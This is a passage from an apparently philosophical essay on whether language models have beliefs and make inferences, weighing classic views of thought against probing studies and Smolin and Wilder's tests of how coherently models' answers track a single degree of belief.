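The last row needs the most defence, because chatting with a model looks like giving it reasons. Given 1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 4 → ?, a model can work out that the answer is 9. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that this looks like learning and not much like association. But they argue that nobody can respond to a reason without believing it, that a model's beliefs would be in its weights, and that its weights don't change during a chat.

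This argument depends on leaving out occurrent judgements. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count these as thoughts, and Chalmers places them in a network's activity, which changes with every word. A person who has just heard that Ann saw Bill can conclude that somebody saw Bill, even if the news never enters long-term memory. Gottlieb and colleagues' classification of training is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues' network learned through ordinary training to follow chains of variables, so such training can produce and change a mechanism that follows a rule.

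Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, considers it fairly uncontroversial that language models make inferences. He counts a system as reasoning across domains if it regularly draws reasonably good conclusions on many subjects without merely repeating memorised text. For example, he asked a model what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, and it explained that gravity would move the roll towards the lower side. Gottlieb and colleagues would reply that a capacity can involve inference even if the system as a whole doesn't make the inference, as when the brain's visual system works out how far away something is. Rothschild may be right about what models can do, but his notion of inference doesn't require constituents to control each step.

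### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth |
| Coherence | It is roughly consistent, extends to combinations of sentences and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence |
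| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing its answers |

Accuracy and coherence are each weak evidence of belief by themselves. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that had been more than 80% accurate at telling true sentences from false ones. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained it on other negated sentences. The probe had detected a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but didn't combine correctly with "not", so it could not have told "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Coherence alone doesn't identify a model's beliefs either, because what most Westerners believe may be just as coherent.

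This is a reason for caution about studies such as *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), which used classifiers to check whether Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models believed their own denials of sentience. The classifiers indicated that the models did, but that conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the classifiers detect belief rather than, for instance, what people commonly accept.

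Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that anyone could identify stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models behave coherently enough to make this possible. They gave nine models 500 cases on each of three subjects: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 in three sizes, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each model answered sixteen questions about every case, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide, such as whether to accept a bet.

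Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. The probability of a "yes" to a given decision was then

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

They estimated α and β separately for each decision. If β is large, the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as z passes a threshold. Suppose a bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise. The bet is worth taking if 2z is greater than 1 − z, so the threshold is one third.

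| | "Yes" when z = 0.2 | "Yes" when z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 33% | 67% |
| β = 4 | 6% | 94% |

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they tended to respond differently when the same decision was phrased as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate.

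*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes that other researchers have found that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. The two findings are compatible. If a model gives a 60% chance that Ann saw Bill and a 50% chance that she didn't, the figures break a rule, but both might still rise and fall with the same z.

Another result is relevant to the argument about chatting. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the text in a model's context can change the degree of belief it expresses.

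The test provides little evidence about structured content, because it covers one yes-or-no question at a time and a single number has no parts. A system with an unstructured state for "this player is the werewolf" could pass. Researchers could test for constituents by telling a model that Ann saw Bill. They would then check whether its decisions about Ann, Bill and whether anybody saw Bill all changed together, while its decisions about whether Bill saw Ann did not change.

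### What the philosophers would require

The table below applies the philosophers' views to a model that seems to believe that Ann saw Bill. Only Davidson's verdict is one he stated himself, and it concerns machines in general. The other verdicts are inferences from what each philosopher said about thought.

| | What he would require | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | An inner sentence that means that Ann saw Bill, plays the role of a belief and has parts that the model processes by their form | Interventions have found reusable parts in simple tasks, but not a belief role, and they don't settle what the parts refer to | Not shown (inferred) |
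| Sellars | A state with the role of "Ann saw Bill" in perception, inference and action, governed by standards of correctness | Models draw many of the right inferences, and training corrects them, but a model that handles only text has little perception or action | A partial match at most (inferred) |
| Quine | Dispositions to assent that make "believes that Ann saw Bill" a good description | Smolin and Wilder found steady dispositions on three other subjects | An acceptable way of talking, with no single correct division into parts (inferred) |
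| Davidson | A largely true and coherent set of attitudes, responses to objects that the interpreter can perceive too, and the concept of belief | Smolin and Wilder found coherence, but only in typed answers | Typed answers are not enough (his own) |
| Lewis and Stalnaker | A state that guides the model as if Ann saw Bill and, for Stalnaker, that is there because she did, in favourable conditions | The Othello network's states followed the board and guided its moves | Belief to some extent, if the same holds for Ann and Bill (inferred) |

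Lederman and Mahowald cite Davidson as a source of interpretationism, but the claim that new names are evidence of belief in language models is their own. Davidson's requirement of shared objects is a problem for a model that has received only text. Chalmers considers a similar worry, that the content of a state depends on a system's surroundings as well as its computations. He replies that for many purposes we can use a description in place of the thing itself, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. For the name "Ann", the description might be "the woman whom the text calls Ann". If nobody outside the text fits that description, the model may have a thought with the right structure that is not about any actual person.
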